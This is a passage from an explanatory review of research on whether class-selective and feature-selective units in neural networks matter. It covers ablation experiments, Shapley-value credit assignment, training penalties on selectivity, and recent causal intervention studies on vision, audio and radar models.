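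selectivity = max over classes y of Σ P(t | y) · log₂( P(t | y) / P(t) )

Here t is either "active" or "inactive". With ten equally common digits, a unit that is active for every 7 and for no other digit scores log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits. A unit that is active for exactly five of the ten digits scores log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Mutual information reverses the ranking, with 0.47 bits for the first unit and 1 bit for the second.

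When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a digit network together, removing those with low mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing units with high selectivity or high mutual information usually did the most damage.

An imaginary network with four units shows how both can be true:

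| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | first | 0.2 | 8 |
| C | second | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | second | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more to the network, but the two most selective units overall matter least, because units in the second layer are both more selective and easier to replace. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

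Amjad and colleagues think this resolves the conflict, but it can't explain everything, because Morcos and colleagues found no positive relation within layers either. Batch normalisation may account for part of the difference. Morcos and colleagues generally used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found that the relation was weak in networks that had it.

The cumulative tests also show how redundant units can be. In one CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the 500 units in the fourth hidden layer before the network could no longer classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. They also cite a finding from *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) that removing a pair of units often does more damage than the sum of removing each separately. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025)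 similarly argues that scoring neurons one by one in transformers overlooks their joint effects.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, handle redundancy with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A unit's Shapley value is the accuracy it adds when units are switched on one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose a network recognises 90% of bedrooms with one or both of its two bed units on, and 50% with both off. Removing either unit alone doesn't change accuracy, so single ablation gives both a value of 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever unit comes first adds 40 percentage points and the other adds none, so each gets 20.

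They applied the method to small digit networks with 200 hidden units. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%. The penalty, especially the kind that pushes many weights to zero, also produced hubs, which are units that contribute to several digits, so the most valuable units in such a network are not specific to one class.

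### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues combined class-by-class accuracy with the removal of several units. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each one's removal hurt the recognition of a given scene. They did the ranking on training pictures and the final tests on other pictures. These are the results for "ski resort":

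| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 0.27% |

The pattern holds for scenes in general. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Recognizing a scene therefore depends on a small set of units in this layer, and that set is almost enough on its own.

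However, Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their selectivity. The connection with selectivity comes from the concepts the units were labelled with. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units that were among the top four for many scenes had a higher IoU with their concept than those that were among the top four for one scene or none. A snow unit helps with several kinds of scene, so its class selectivity may well be modest even though it is quite selective for snow. This is a further reason not to apply results about class selectivity to selectivity for features.

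In another experiment, Bau and colleagues did choose units by selectivity. They removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" from one layer of a network that generates pictures of churches. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on the 20 units most specific to doors added doors to buildings, but almost never to the sky. This is direct evidence that these selective units affect what the network generates. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units can also produce trees. The experiment also didn't test networks that recognise pictures.

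### Rewarding or penalising selectivity in training

All these experiments damage a network after training. Leavitt and Morcos object that this can only show what happens when a unit goes missing from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

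loss = −Σ y(c) · log ŷ(c) − α · S

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ(c) is the network's predicted probability for class c. S is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units of each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. The loss penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. With α = −1, for example, an average index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

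For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results over 20 training runs per setting were:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with α = 0 |
| +5 | higher than with α = 0 | about 25% |

A moderate penalty improved the network's accuracy by two points. With penalties stronger than α = −3.5, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, and the gap widened as the penalty increased. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty didn't improve accuracy, but it could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% loss. A network similar to VGG-16 lost about 1% when its selectivity fell to a tenth of its original level. Rewarding selectivity reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy even at the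 smallest reward tested.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had merely moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They first compared the networks using a measure that ignores rotations. The penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the layer. They also searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity, and this maximum fell as the penalty grew. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, however, so some combinations of units close to the output remained about as selective as before.

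The index can also fall without any loss of information. If a unit has mean responses of 10 to its favoured class and 2 to the rest, adding 20 to every response lowers its index from 0.67 to 0.15, but the next layer can subtract the 20. Such shifts can't be the only change, because Leavitt and Morcos's comparison is unaffected by them and still found a difference, and a second measure of selectivity also fell. But shifts may have contributed to the very low index values.

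They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The evidence is strong that most of this selectivity is unnecessary in the networks they trained. It doesn't follow that selective units do nothing in a network trained in the ordinary way, or that a network could do without units that respond to snow or curves.

Selectivity has other effects that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, tested such networks on altered pictures. Networks with lower selectivity did better on pictures with everyday corruptions, by up to 4 points on Tiny ImageNet. They also did better relative to their accuracy on clean pictures for 12 of 15 kinds of corruption, so the advantage was not just due to higher clean accuracy. But they did worse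 on adversarial pictures, which contain small changes calculated to cause an error, and small changes to the input had a larger effect on their output. There may therefore be no single level of selectivity that is best for every purpose.

### Class-selective units in early training

It is puzzling that networks learn class selectivity if they don't need it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50s through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass in all four of the network's successive blocks of layers. Within a few passes it fell in the first three blocks, but it stayed high in the last one.

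In the first three blocks of the trained network, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels at random, but in the last block it did more. Removing the selective channels of the first and third blocks did more damage early in training than later, though still less than random removal.

The researchers then strongly penalised selectivity in the first three blocks (α = −20). Networks penalised from the start learned much less well, but accuracy was close to normal if the penalty began after the first pass or later. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity early in training is critical to its success, and that the selectivity in the earlier blocks of trained networks is left over from this phase. They speculate that while the layers still compute similar things, class-selective units offer a crude shortcut that later layers can use.

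The word "critical" may be too strong. With α = −1, a penalty from the start made little difference. When the researchers applied a strong penalty for only the first few passes and then removed it, the network slowly recovered over the next 20 or more passes. The penalty was also very large. With α = −20, an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the 6.9 classification loss of a network that guesses among 1,000 classes. Training is clearly sensitive to such a penalty at the start, but part of the harm may come from the disruption itself and not from the lack of selective units. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four passes also left the network worse off.

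### How the findings fit together

Most of these results are compatible, as the bed unit shows. Removing it lowers accuracy by 0.2 points overall and by 15 points on bedrooms. If the network had a second bed unit, removing either one might have no effect, while removing both could be disastrous. If training had penalised selectivity, the network might recognise bedrooms equally well from a pattern over many units, without having a bed unit. Neither possibility changes the effect of removing the only bed unit from the actual network.

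Morcos et al. and Ranadive et al. both found that class-selective units in early and middle layers matter less than other units. Units in these layers mostly compute general features that many classes share, so a unit that already favours one class may be little use to the layers above. But both studies measured overall performance, so these units may still matter for the classes they favour.

### The comparison with saliency maps

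In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos use these results to argue more broadly that research on single neurons has the same faults as research on saliency maps. Both, they say, produce appealing results that people accept without testing whether they reflect how the network works. A picture or label for a neuron can also lead people to assume that the neuron is typical of the network.

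Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and they improve one in steps:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of the network's function. This is untestable, because nobody can say what would count against it.
2. If feature selectivity is important, there should be feature-selective neurons. This is testable, but finding such neurons doesn't show that they do anything.
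3. If feature selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing feature-selective neurons should lower accuracy. This at least concerns cause and effect.
4. Removing neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on pictures with that feature, such as round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

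The last version is much better than the others because it includes a rival explanation and a result that would favour that explanation. Zhou and colleagues had already shown something close to its first half, that selectivity predicts damage to particular classes. But they compared units only with random directions, not with combinations chosen for the same feature.

There seems to be no direct published reply to the criticism, but some published work partly answers it. Leavitt and Morcos themselves praise an earlier study by Bau's group on image generators as a good example of a causal test. They also co-wrote the study by Ranadive and colleagues, which reports that class-selective units play a useful role early in training.

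The comparison with saliency maps is also only partly fair, because a unit's recorded responses, unlike some saliency maps, always depend on the network. Evidence that the responses matter may still be missing. Most of the image experiments that Leavitt and Morcos cite against single neurons concern class selectivity, while much of the research they criticise concerns features. The evidence for features is more favourable. In a 2018 experiment by Ukita, which Leavitt and Morcos describe in *Selectivity considered harmful*, removing orientation-selective units did more damage than removing unselective ones.

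### Causal tests since 2025

Recent work tends to intervene on groups of units. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removes sets of connected units that represent a concept, in convolutional networks and vision transformers. For transformers, it measures the loss of accuracy instead of the drop in the class score, because these networks rescale their activations in every layer, which can hide a change in the score even when the decision changes.

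*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tests the effects of suppressing and activating face-selective units in Topo-Omni, a model that arranges its units on a sheet, where the face-selective ones form clusters. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes pictures impaired face recognition. Activating 15% of them made the model report a face for nearly every input. This supports inferring function from selectivity for faces, at least in a model with such clusters, where suppressing a group may leave few units elsewhere that can do the same job.

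A test on sound had a more mixed result. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switches off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model. This affected the targeted classes more than switching off random neurons did, but it also made the model better at recognising country and pop.

The clearest case against the inference comes from Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*. They studied a vision transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, which suffer from a grainy noise called speckle. Because they generated the test scenes themselves, they could run the same scene with and without speckle. They then replaced the activations of chosen neurons in the noisy run with those from the clean run, and calculated

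recovery = (restored score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score)

where the score is the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene. They had identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle. Restoring these gave a recovery of −2.5%, so the reconstruction became slightly worse. Restoring 64 other neurons, about 2% of the units in the first layer's small network, gave a recovery of 44.1%. When the researchers did this but held the 36 speckle neurons at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

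The 64 neurons evidently carry information about the scene. Clean activations from a different scene, scaled to have an equally large effect on the layer's output, made the reconstruction worse (−20.2% recovery).

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Singh and Krishna chose the 64 neurons for their estimated effect on the score. However, they did test them on new scenes. In deeper layers, with equal numbers of neurons, choosing by estimated effect gave a recovery of 18.8%, compared with −3.1% for choosing by selectivity. Speckle is also an unusual target, because a neuron that responds to noise may carry no information about the scene underneath, so there may be nothing useful to restore. The result is strong evidence against using selectivity for a disturbance to decide where to repair a network, but weaker evidence about units selective for beds or faces, which the network is supposed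 to recognise.
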